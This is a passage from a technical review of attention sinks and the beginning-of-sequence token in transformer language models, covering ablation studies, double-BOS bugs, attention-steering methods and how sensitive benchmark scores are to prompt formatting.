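The omitted part matters most when a head is close to its threshold. Suppose an edit raises the third token's score in the worked head from 4 to 6. With the first token present, the third token's weight rises from 27% to 73%. Without the first token, the third token already has 96% of the attention, and the edit raises this only to just over 99%. The sink therefore makes the head more sensitive to this edit. A sink damps edits that leave a head inactive, but not edits that switch the head on or off.

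### The one-word test in Gemma

Barbero and colleagues tested their account on Gemma 7B, using a paragraph about Shakespeare. They changed "greatest" to "best" in the phrase "the greatest writer in the English language" and compared the model's internal representations before and after the edit, which kept the number of tokens the same. The edit changed the representations much more without the BOS token than with it. Removing the token also made the attention patterns smoother in the four heads they plotted.

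Another test used prompts that asked for the sum of increasingly long lists of numbers. As expected from over-mixing, the tokens' final vectors were closer to their average without the BOS token than with it, and the difference grew with the length of the list.

The one-word test is suggestive, but it covers a single edit to a single text, and the result is shown only as a pair of images, without numbers. It also measures internal representations, so it does not show whether the model's answers changed. A more serious problem is that Gemma was trained with a BOS token, so removing the token takes away the sink but also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Small models that always had the token in training predict text far worse without it, and a model impaired in this way might be oversensitive to any edit.

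The result may not carry over to other models either. Peng and colleagues found that the sink in Llama-3.1-8B stays largely intact without the BOS token, so the same test on that model would compare two versions with almost equally strong sinks.

### Does dense attention always mix more?

*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) shows that spreading attention more widely does not always make tokens more alike, although the over-mixing account assumes that it does. The matrices that a head applies to the values can push tokens apart by more than the averaging brings them together, provided that the residual stream preserves the original vectors.

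In trained models, denser attention rarely makes tokens less similar. When the researchers replaced the attention weights in Llama-3-8B with uniform ones, the similarity between tokens rose considerably. According to their approximation, denser attention must increase similarity in about half of the heads across the models they tested, and must reduce it in only a few.

Even so, the need to limit mixing does not explain why the attention goes to the first token. A head in which every token attended only to itself would also prevent mixing, and some heads do attend heavily to the current token. In Gemma 7B, 9.5% of heads put at least 40% of their attention there, compared with 0.6% in Llama-3.1-8B.

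Súkeník and colleagues suggest that sinks are more common than tokens attending to themselves because sinks incur a smaller weight penalty. In a simplified case with $n$ tokens that all point in different directions, a sink needs a query-key matrix with one large singular value, and the penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. For each token to attend to itself, the matrix must tell all $n$ tokens apart, and the penalty is proportional to $n$. With 1,024 tokens, the second penalty is 32 times the first. Training usually penalizes large weights, so it should favour the sink, though having tokens attend to themselves can be better if the resulting update is useful.

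### Model size and context length

The sum in the bound grows with the number of layers, heads and tokens. Barbero and colleagues therefore expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They measured the sink rate in three Llama 3.1 models on 170 texts, counting a head only if it gave the BOS token more than 80% of its attention on average:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink rate (threshold 0.8) |
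|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The threshold is much stricter than the usual 0.3, which lowers all three rates. The trend fits the prediction but could have other explanations. For example, larger models may have stronger sinks partly because they have learned more. Sun and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to rise when training goes well. Doubling the training text of their 7-billion-parameter model from 100 to 200 billion tokens improved its predictions and raised the sink rate from 46% to 63%.

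The evidence on context length is mixed. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sink, and those trained on longer texts had much stronger ones, but all the models reached a similar loss.

Sun and colleagues found no such trend in their larger models, where the sink rate was 42% with a maximum length of 256 tokens and 46% with 1,024 or 4,096. The rate depended instead on whether training included predictions from short contexts. When they computed the loss only on positions from 2,048 to 6,144, the sink rate dropped to 6%, while perplexity was 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the standard model. They conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, because a head that focuses on nearby words can put its remaining attention on the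 first token instead of on distant words.

The two sets of experiments may be compatible. The small models had seen little text and their sinks were still growing, so a longer context may have made the sink form sooner without changing its final strength. But the models trained only on late positions had some of the weakest sinks, when they should have had the strongest if long contexts made strong sinks necessary.

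### When softmax attention needs a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax attention cannot solve a simple task without a sink. The input is a BOS token followed by ordinary tokens and one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens since the BOS token, including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero.

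The task imitates heads like the apostrophe head. Ran-Milo also cites a head in Llama-2-7B, described by Guo and colleagues in 2024, that has varied attention patterns on code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that a one-layer model solves the task almost perfectly but, at positions without a trigger, gives substantial attention to ordinary tokens. Its output at those positions must be close to zero, even in very short texts, where there are no other tokens whose values could cancel out. The model must therefore map ordinary tokens to values near zero. But then it has almost no information about them when the trigger arrives, so it cannot output their average. Only the BOS token can have a value of zero without causing this problem, because the average excludes it. As the model's worst-case error approaches zero, its attention to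 the BOS token at positions without a trigger must therefore approach 100%.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model consists only of attention, without feed-forward networks.
- Each token carries a marker that identifies it as the BOS token, the trigger or an ordinary token.
- The rest of each token's content is random and independent of the other tokens.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer at one or more positions. One of Ran-Milo's trained models, which had four layers of four heads each, solved the task even though one head almost ignored the BOS token.

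Súkeník and colleagues point to a further assumption they consider strong, which is that any pair of tokens that can occur together in a text can also occur in exactly the second and third positions. Their own proof does not need this assumption and allows for position embeddings. It does assume that the BOS token's value is zero and that the token vectors meet some geometric conditions, which the researchers found to hold in pretrained models.

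The sink is necessary because softmax attention weights must sum to one. Ran-Milo also considers ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not normalize the rest to a fixed total. All the weights can then be zero, so the model can output zero without a sink. Ran-Milo proves that ReLU attention can solve the task exactly with no attention to the BOS token, and the trained ReLU models had no sinks either.

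A *learned sink logit*, which adds a trained term to the softmax denominator, similarly avoids the need for a sink because it lets a head withhold attention from every token. The proof is therefore limited to ordinary softmax attention on tasks of this type. It is unclear how much of a language model's work resembles the task.

### The sink as an implicit gate

The worked head can also be described as a gate. If the first token's value is exactly zero, the head's output at position $i$ is

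$$\sum_{j} a_{ij} v_j = g_i \sum_{j \ge 2} \tilde a_{ij} v_j, \qquad g_i = 1 - a_{i1} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j \ge 2} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{i1}\Big)$$

Here $\tilde a_{ij}$ are the weights that the head would have without the first token, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The factor $g_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how well the other tokens match the query. It is 0.02 for the head in the worked example. A sink with a zero value thus scales the head's output by a factor that depends on the input.

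Sun and colleagues base this view on experiments. When they gave each head an explicit gate computed from the current token's representation, the sink rate fell from 46% to 6% at the same perplexity. Gates that ignored the current representation left most of the sink in place. They conclude that the sink is a learned substitute for a gate and is unnecessary when the model has a real one.

This result and the models trained only on late positions show that a language model can predict text equally well without most of its sink. Some ways of weakening the sink do make predictions worse. For example, Sun and colleagues' model with the smallest heads had a perplexity of 11.3 instead of 10.1. But smaller heads also have less capacity for everything else, so the weaker sink may not be the reason.

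The gate view is compatible with the other accounts, since a gate near zero is a no-op and a model with many such gates mixes its tokens less. It differs from them in its practical implication, which is that an explicit gate can replace the sink if the model needs only the gating.

### Consequences for brittleness

Equal perplexity does not mean that two models respond equally to edits, since perplexity averages over ordinary text. The worked head gives a first idea of what to expect. Suppose an edit changes the third token's value by a small vector $\delta$ and leaves all scores alone:

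| Version of the head | Change in output |
|---|---|
| First token present | $0.0066\,\delta$ |
| First token deleted, no substitute | $0.333\,\delta$ |
| First token deleted, learned sink logit of 5 | $0.0066\,\delta$ |
| First token deleted, output gate of 0.02 | $0.0066\,\delta$ |

Deleting the sink makes the head fifty times more sensitive to this edit, a change in the same direction as the Gemma result. Either substitute restores the original sensitivity. A model trained with a gate should therefore be about as sensitive as one with a sink, if it learns to use the gate in the same way.

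An experiment in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) comes close to testing this. Wang trained small models that differed only in their attention design. In each head, Wang then corrupted the shortest quarter of the value vectors by adding to each one a vector from unrelated text, scaled to 40% of the head's median length. At 124 million parameters, the loss rose by 0.110 with standard attention but only by 0.021 with learned sink logits. With gates on the value vectors, it rose by 0.029 or 0.042, depending on the type of gate. At 350 million parameters, it rose by 0.119 with standard attention and 0.015 with sink logits.

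The sink logits helped by drawing attention away from the corrupted vectors. They took up 31% of all attention in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one. The standard models had only weak sinks, with the first token receiving 6% and 11% of attention. The comparison may also somewhat understate how well the standard models can perform, because their first token had an unusually short value vector, so the corruption probably affected it in many heads. Those heads relied on the first token adding little to their output, and the corruption would have made it add more.

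The protection also had limits. When Wang doubled the corruption, the model whose gate depended only on the length of each value vector did worse than the standard model. All of Wang's gates use one value vector at a time, unlike those of Sun and colleagues. Noise inside a model also differs from an edit to a prompt.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, found that gated attention reduced the first token's share of attention from 15% to 1% in models with 2.8 billion parameters. Their measure of how strongly the training gradient concentrates on the first token's value fell from 28 to 4. The gradient indicates how much the loss would change if that value changed slightly, so the gated model appears to depend less on the value's exact content. These results don't show how the model responds to edits elsewhere in the prompt.

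None of the accounts predicts that sensitivity to prompts will disappear. Damping applies equally to prompt edits whether or not they change the task, so it cannot remove brittleness without also making the model less responsive to its instructions. It also does little to reduce the sensitivity of active heads. If a head responds to the colon after "Answer", replacing the colon with an arrow could take the head below its threshold. This is true whether a sink or a gate sets the threshold, because a gate computed from the token's representation changes when the representation does.

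A strong sink does not prevent brittleness. Mistral-7B has a strong sink, yet Hugging Face's warning about wrong role markers is about chat models built on it.

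## What happens when the first token is removed, repeated or edited

Some models predict text just as well without a BOS token, and others fail completely. This seems to depend mainly on whether the model saw text without the token during training. How well a model predicts without the token is a surprisingly poor guide to what happened to its attention sink.

### Training with and without a fixed BOS token

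Barbero and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each, varying how the BOS token appeared in the data. They joined documents end to end and cut the result into chunks of 2,048 tokens. Some models were trained with a BOS token at the start of every chunk, others with one at the start of every document, and others with only an end marker after each document. They also varied the attention mask, so that a token could attend either to everything earlier in its chunk, including unrelated documents, or only to its own document, plus the BOS token if the chunk began with one.

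They then tested each model on 100 validation texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens:

| BOS token in training | Attention limited to | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without | Loss with BOS | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in every chunk | Chunk | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| First in every chunk | Document | 90.56% | 0.00% | 2.67 | 7.78 |
| First in every document | Document | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
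| None, only end markers | Chunk | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 |

In the last row, the end marker served as the BOS token during the test.

A loss of 7.56 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,900, compared with 15 when the BOS token is present. The models in the first two rows were trained only on inputs that began with this token. The model in the third row was also trained on chunks cut from the middle of documents, which begin with ordinary words. It learned to form a sink with or without the BOS token, so removing the token barely increased its loss.

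The fragility therefore came from the training convention. When the token was present, the third model had nearly as strong a sink as the first two. Removing the token lowered its sink rate by 33 percentage points but raised its loss by only 0.01. Another model, trained with document-limited attention and only end markers, had a sink rate of just 28%, yet its loss of 2.67 was as low as any in the table.

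In the first two rows, the sink and the predictions collapse together. The models may have failed because they lost their sink or because they were reading a kind of input they had never encountered, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### Gemma and other released models

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 18 released models, mostly with texts of 4,096 tokens. They also tried keeping the BOS token but setting the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appeared. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for nine of the models.

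| Model | BOS token present | BOS token removed | BOS token present, massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | 5.13 | 5.12 | 8,977 |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | 9.07 | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 4.99 | 5.00 | 26 million |
| **Gemma-7B** | 6.40 | 311 million | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| **Gemma-2-2B** | 8.05 | 57.14 | 101.73 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 6.38 | 122.60 | 7.09 |
| **Gemma-3-1B** | 9.79 | 11.67 | 10.21 |
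| **Gemma-3-4B** | 6.88 | 8.47 | 172.25 |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 5.49 | 14.35 | 5.52 |

All six Gemma models got worse without the BOS token, some of them drastically. In the 12 models from other families, removing it never raised perplexity by more than 0.02. Gemma behaves like the small models that were always trained with the token in first position, while Llama behaves like those that were sometimes trained without it. We would expect Gemma to behave this way if Google's training data for it always started with the token.

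Gemma-7B's perplexity of 311 million without the beginning-of-sequence token is far worse than random guessing. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 256,000, so Gemma-7B must be giving high probability to wrong tokens. This makes the result of Barbero and colleagues' one-word test on the same model even harder to attribute to the missing sink, although removing the token may do less damage in a paragraph as short as theirs.

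The last column shows that Llama-2-7B works without its BOS token but not without its massive activations. When the BOS token is left out of the input, the first word of the text acquires massive activations instead. When Owen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero inside the model, no other token took over. Deleting the first tokens from the cache after they have been processed, as Xiao and colleagues did, ruins the model's output for the same reason. The remaining tokens have already been processed as later tokens, so none of them can serve as the first.

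When Owen and colleagues replaced the massive activations in Llama-2-7B with their average over other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.13, so a constant is enough in their place.

Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-12B show the reverse pattern. Setting their massive activations to zero did little harm, but removing the BOS token did a lot. These two models must use the token in a way that does not depend on massive activations. They may still use it as an attention sink, because sinks can form without massive activations.

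### Why sink loss and performance loss come apart

Peng and colleagues measured loss and sink rate on the same released models, using the first 64 tokens of 1,024 web documents. When the BOS token was removed from Llama-3.1-8B's input, the sink remained from the third layer onwards, but the loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79, a 14% increase in perplexity. In Mistral-7B, removing the token nearly eliminated the sink, yet the loss fell from 2.44 to 2.39. If predictions got worse because the sink disappeared, the loss should have risen in Mistral and barely changed in Llama.

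One reason for the mismatch is that the BOS token marks the start of a document, where a title or an introduction is more likely than the middle of an argument. All of the test texts started at the beginning of a document, so this information was correct, and removing it would hurt predictions even if every attention head behaved as before.

In Llama, the first word may also be harder to read without the BOS token, because it becomes the sink and its vector loses most of what distinguishes it from other words. With a BOS token in front, the word comes second and keeps its content. In Mistral, the first word does not become a sink, so it should stay readable with or without the BOS token. This difference would help explain why only Llama got worse, but Peng and colleagues did not test that explanation.

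Mistral's sink may also have moved instead of disappearing, since the sink rate measures only attention to the first position. Owen and colleagues still found massive activations in Mistral without the BOS token, and setting those to zero raised perplexity from 5.00 to 1.8 million, so the model evidently still relied on some token's activations. That token could plausibly be a full stop or line break, because such tokens can become sinks in other models.

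The short texts limit how far we can generalize the Llama result. Llama-3.2-1B's loss rose by 0.10 in the test by Peng and colleagues, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text did not change in the test by Owen and colleagues. These results are compatible if the BOS token mainly helps near the start of a text. An average increase of 0.10 over the first 64 tokens, with no change afterwards, would average only about 0.0015 over 4,096 tokens, enough to raise a perplexity of 9.07 to 9.08. The long texts may also have started in the middle of an article, where a BOS token gives no useful signal.

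In a much simpler setting, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues found that the BOS token mattered most at the start of a sequence (*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, 2025). They trained small transformers on sequences of coin flips, where each sequence came from a single coin but the coins had different biases. The best possible prediction at each position is known exactly, and without a BOS token, the models did not come close to it at the first few positions.

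A small calculation shows how the token could help. If every bias is equally likely, the best estimate of the chance of tails after $k$ tails in $n$ flips is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. An attention head that averages over the flips, counting tails as 1 and the other side as 0, can only produce $k/n$. After a single flip that lands on tails, this gives 100%, while the best estimate is 67%. Now add a BOS token whose value is 0.5 and let it receive twice the attention of each flip. The average becomes

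$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 + k}{n+2} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

which is exactly the best estimate. After 98 flips with 60 tails, the estimates are 61.0% with the token and 61.2% without it, so it hardly matters any more.

In this example, the BOS token supplies a default guess, and its value vector is not close to zero. Riechers and colleagues attribute the token's benefit partly to a value vector like this one and partly to its use as an attention sink. Removing the token can therefore deprive a model of both a place for spare attention and useful information. If another token can become the sink, only the loss of information has to affect the model's predictions.

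### Repeated BOS tokens

Peng and colleagues also repeated the first token up to eight times and measured the loss on the text after the copies. In one version they repeated the BOS token, and in the other they used no BOS token and repeated the first word.

| Model | Repeated token | One copy | Five copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | BOS token | 2.66 | 2.80 | 2.93 |
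| | First word | 2.79 | 2.86 | 2.90 |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | BOS token | 3.22 | 3.56 | 3.92 |
| | First word | 3.32 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| **Mistral-7B** | BOS token | 2.44 | 2.60 | 2.91 |
| | First word | 2.39 | 2.41 | 2.44 |

Two copies of the BOS token, the most common case in practice, raised the loss from 2.66 to 2.68 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.22 to 3.27 in Llama-3.2-1B. Perplexity rose by about 2% and 5% respectively. With three copies, the smaller model's loss was 3.36, higher than with no BOS token.

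Extra copies of the first token probably do harm by making the sink too strong. Later layers treat every copy in the run as a first token. If all the copies have the same key, $n$ of them contribute $n$ times as much to the softmax denominator as one does, which is equivalent to adding $\log n$ to the first token's score.

Suppose a head gives each BOS token a score of 5, a relevant token a score of 6 and two other tokens a score of 0. With one BOS token, the relevant token gets 73% of the attention. With two it gets 57%, and with eight only 25%. If the relevant token's score were 10, it would still get 95% with eight BOS tokens. Repetition thus mostly affects heads that are close to the threshold between active and inactive. In a real model, the copies are at slightly different distances from the token that attends to them, so their scores would not be exactly equal.

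Repeating an ordinary word did much less damage than repeating the BOS token. Peng and colleagues conclude that a sink built from the first position is a more stable, meaningless target for attention than one built from the BOS token's embedding. But the losses also fit another explanation: ordinary text sometimes repeats a word, while a run of eight BOS tokens almost never occurs in training.

### Double-BOS bugs

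A duplicate BOS token is a common bug because the chat template and the tokenizer can each add one. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises developers either to format and tokenize the text in one call or to stop the tokenizer from adding its own special tokens.

llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal computers, has code that removes duplicates, but this has not always worked. According to llama.cpp's *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos*, the settings passed to the program could disagree with those of the chat template. The removal step was then skipped, and the model received two BOS tokens. The fix was to read the settings from the template. An earlier change by the contributor ochafik, in *tool-call*, dealt with another double-BOS fault by dropping the tokens from the template.

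Users can end up with a duplicate BOS token without doing anything unusual. In the forum thread *about bos token*, a user reported loading a Llama 3 model in the standard way and sending it a one-word greeting. The program warned that the final prompt now started with two BOS tokens.

A duplicate BOS token can also distort research. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports one in the published code for Attention Tracker, Hung and colleagues' method for detecting malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. Attention Tracker compares the attention that different parts of the prompt receive. The extra token shifted the rest of the prompt one place to the right, so the code measured attention over slightly wrong stretches of text. This happened with the Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 templates, which all contain a BOS token. Qwen2's template has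 none, so its tokens stayed in place, although a related error in counting tokens remained.

The shift itself should have almost no effect. In models with RoPE, attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, and moving all the words by one place doesn't change those distances. Any effect on the output has to come from the extra token. For Llama models, Peng and colleagues' figures suggest that this effect is small on average, though it could still change an answer when two possible next tokens have almost equal probabilities. A missing BOS token is a much more serious fault in Gemma.

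### Adjusting the attention to the first token

Another way to test the influence of the first token is to leave it in place and change how much attention it gets. Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, multiply its attention weight by a factor $\gamma$ and then rescale all the weights so that they sum to one again:

$$a_1' = \frac{\gamma\,a_1}{1+(\gamma-1)\,a_1}, \qquad a_j' = \frac{a_j}{1+(\gamma-1)\,a_1} \quad \text{for } j \ge 2$$

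If the first token has 80% of the attention and $\gamma$ is 0.6, its share falls to 71% and every other weight grows by 47%. If it has only 5%, the same factor raises the other weights by just 2%. Changing $\gamma$ therefore affects the other weights more when the sink is strong. Setting $\gamma$ to 2 has the same effect on the attention weights as duplicating the BOS token, if both copies have the same key.

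Han and colleagues say that a smaller $\gamma$ sharpens attention to the rest of the text and a larger one flattens it. Changing $\gamma$ makes the differences between the other tokens' attention weights grow or shrink, but their ratios stay the same. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, changing $\gamma$ only makes the head's output larger or smaller, without changing its direction.

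A first experiment scaled attention to the first token by the same factor in every head and layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then repeated this for the second, third, middle and last tokens. Adjusting the first token gave the largest and most consistent improvements. The best direction depended on the task. Judging the sentiment of film reviews improved with more attention to the first token, while answering yes-or-no questions about a passage improved with less. The best direction also differed between heads, so the full method uses labelled examples to find which heads benefit from an increase and which from a decrease, and adjusts only the larger group.

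This method raised the model's average accuracy from 59.6% to 71.4% on seven classification tasks and from 58.8% to 61.5% on seven multiple-choice tests. It did not change the model's weights, and the search took four to five minutes on one graphics processor.

Some of the classification gains are hard to interpret because the starting scores were low. On a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, where random guessing would get about half right, Llama scored 44.6% and Qwen-2-7B only 13.0%. Qwen-2-7B must have been giving invalid answers or systematically choosing the wrong label. Its score rose to 54.4% with the method of Han and colleagues, who list "format traps" among the errors it corrects.

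The labelled examples also give ZeroTuning information that the unmodified model lacks. Han and colleagues used the same 500 examples to fine-tune a small set of added weights, which raised accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 69.6% to 81.2%, compared with 82.4% for ZeroTuning. But a version of ZeroTuning that works without labels, by choosing the factor that makes the model most confident, performed nearly as well.

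The gains were much smaller when another group tested the method. *BOS Summary* used it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four reading and reasoning tasks and a prompt that asked the model to think step by step. The average score rose from 56.2 to 56.8. On four image tasks with Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 77.3 to 74.8. This suggests that the large improvements do not carry over to every setting, though it does not refute the original results, because the tasks and prompts were different.

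### Putting the prompt into the first token

The causal mask prevents the first token from containing any information about the rest of the prompt. *BOS Summary*, from November 2026, removes this restriction at a single layer. While the model reads the prompt, the first token can attend to every other token in that layer, and its vector then carries a kind of summary. The mask is otherwise unchanged. Later tokens already attend heavily to the first position, so they can now draw information from it.

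The researchers tested whether they could tell which prompt a summary came from. For 500 inputs, they matched each first-token vector with the input whose average token vector it most resembled. At the best layer, they found the right input 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% expected by chance.

They chose the layer separately for each model and task on a tenth of the data and tested it on the rest. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

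| Task | Direct prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step prompt with BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RACE** (reading comprehension) | 83.3 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| **LogiQA** (logic) | 42.7 | 42.2 | 46.3 |
| **MathQA** (mathematics) | 31.8 | 61.2 | 64.4 |
| **QuAC** (questions in a conversation) | 51.6 | 42.7 | 48.7 |

The average rose from 56.2 with the step-by-step prompt to 60.9, which is 3.6 points above the best competing method. Much of the increase comes from recovering what the step-by-step prompt had lost on RACE and QuAC. Using the better of the two ordinary prompts for each task would give an average of 59.7, so the remaining advantage is 1.2 points. The gain on LogiQA is larger, but scores on that task varied by about three points between runs.

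An earlier method, OutRo, also relaxed the mask for sink tokens. *BOS Summary* reports that OutRo's developers found only marginal gains from this change alone on questions about video and sound. The benefit may depend on the kind of task.

The method also weakened the sink, cutting the first token's share of attention by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and by only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama still improved more, so a weaker sink cannot be the main reason for its gain. The information that the first token now carries is a more likely explanation.

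### Steering compared with ordinary prompt edits

ZeroTuning and BOS Summary show that changes at the first position can alter a model's answers. This finding does not imply that the first position is responsible when changing a colon to an arrow in a prompt produces a different answer.

If a prompt starts with a BOS token and the edit comes later, the causal mask prevents the edit from changing the first token's vector, keys or values in any layer. The edit can still change the queries of later tokens, and therefore how much attention they give to the first token. But it also changes the keys and values of those later tokens, and any of these changes could alter the answer.

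When text has no BOS token, an edit may change the first token itself. In Llama and Qwen models, the sink should remain, since almost any first word can produce it. The word's information could still affect the answer, as it would anywhere else in the prompt.

A better test would be to change the layout of a prompt while holding every head's attention to the first token at its original level. If the answers then stopped changing, the sink would be part of the cause; otherwise, the sensitivity would have to come from how the model processes the rest of the prompt.

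## Sensitivity to templates, formatting and system prompts

Changing a prompt's layout can change a model's test score by tens of percentage points. Part of the difference comes from scoring methods that miss correct answers written in an unexpected form. The rest has several causes that don't require an attention sink, and in most of the experiments the first token stayed the same.

### FormatSpread

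*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a grammar that generates equivalent prompt layouts. Each field of a prompt has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and the text itself. The grammar varies the separators, the spacing, the capitalization and the numbering of answer options, but not the wording. The researchers applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the worked examples and their order fixed within each task.

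The *spread* is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the spread exceeded 70 points on several tasks. In one task, the model has to identify the type of stereotype in a passage. Accuracy was 4% with colons after the descriptors "passage" and "answer" and 83% without them.

The group's search tool, FormatSpread, uses the results so far to choose which layout to test next. With 320 layouts, it found a median spread of 17 points in Llama-2-70B and 6 points in GPT-3.5, though the researchers had to score the two models differently. The spread also depends on how many layouts a study tries, because it is the difference between the best and worst results. Increasing the number of layouts from 10 to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

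No layout was good for every model. The better of two layouts for Llama-2-7B was also better for Llama-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the same layout was better in only 61% of pairs. The effect probably depends on details of each model's training, because these percentages should be higher if some layouts were simply harder to read.

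### One character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, who are not the group behind the survey of attention sinks, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 of them, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. The examples and the question were all inside the user's message, within the model's normal chat template. These are the results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, for the instruction-tuned versions of the models:

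| Model | Worst character | Best character | Spread | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 34% | 52% | 18 | 3.7 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 31% | 60% | 29 | 6.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 42% | 65% | 23 | 5.7 |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 64% | 80% | 16 | 4.1 |
| **GPT-4o** | 33% | 79% | 46 | 8.8 |

The larger Llama model was almost as sensitive as the smaller one. But the typical effect is smaller than the spreads suggest. GPT-4o averaged 69%, and its worst separator, the question mark, accounts for more than half of the variance among all 30 characters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spreads for the four open models were only 2 to 10 points.

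Adding one line to the prompt that stated which character separated the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU from 50% to 64%. This suggests that some separators had not clearly marked for the model where one example ended and the next began.

### How much comes from the scoring

Testers commonly score answers in one of two ways. One is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to the permitted answers, without letting it write anything. These probabilities can all be tiny if the model was about to write something else. The other is to let the model write a response and have a program search the text for the expected answer. The program counts a correct answer as wrong if it doesn't recognize the answer's form.

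Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that these methods create much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and had another language model judge whether each response matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they compared the probabilities of the options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

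Model rankings also became more stable. For the four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.96 whether a program or a judge scored the answers, because the program could recognize equivalent expressions.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, found the same problem in tests of five "wrappers", which are instructions to answer in different forms, such as plain text or the data format JSON. Across 140,000 responses to questions from seven benchmarks, the average gap between the best and worst wrapper was 76 points for Phi-4, 55 for Gemma-2-9B, 22 for Mistral-7B and 2 for Qwen-2.5-72B. Most of the gap came from responses that the scoring program couldn't read. When told to answer in JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its responses with a code-block marker. The program could read only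 3% of the responses, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%.

However, these figures are a poor measure of brittleness. The JSON wrapper forbade such markers, so Phi-4 failed to follow an instruction. Mehta also limited every response to 24 tokens, which is hardly enough for the model to reason before it answers, as one wrapper requires.

Comparing studies also suggests that the scoring method affects measured accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% on ARC-Challenge in the separator experiment and 83% in the experiment with the judge. Gemma-2-9B averaged 61% and 90%. The prompts also differed, but a protocol that gives these models such low scores is probably missing many correct answers they could give.

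### What remains after better scoring

A stable average can hide changes in the answers to individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people check the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was either always right or always wrong, which they cite as evidence that templates matter little. On the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. That share was 48% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The researchers always took the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

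Sadrieh (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* after testing four models. The interaction between the phrasing and the question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual questions, and for more than 70% on some tasks. A phrasing that helps with one question hurts with another, so the effects largely cancel in the average. This variability may not matter to someone comparing models, but it would matter a great deal to someone who asks one question and acts on the answer.

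Unreadable answers can't explain all the sensitivity that Sclar and colleagues found. They got their median spread of 7.5 points by comparing the probabilities of the valid options, so every response counted as a valid answer. When they matched the text of the response instead, the median spread was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. The method could also change which layout scored higher. In the stereotype task, removing the colons raised accuracy from 4% to 83% when they compared probabilities but lowered it from 61% to 33% when they matched text.

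Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to early 2025, so the numbers may overstate how sensitive current models are. Scoring methods seem to explain much of the largest swings in average accuracy, but changes on individual questions remain even with better scoring.

### Prompts that leave the task unclear

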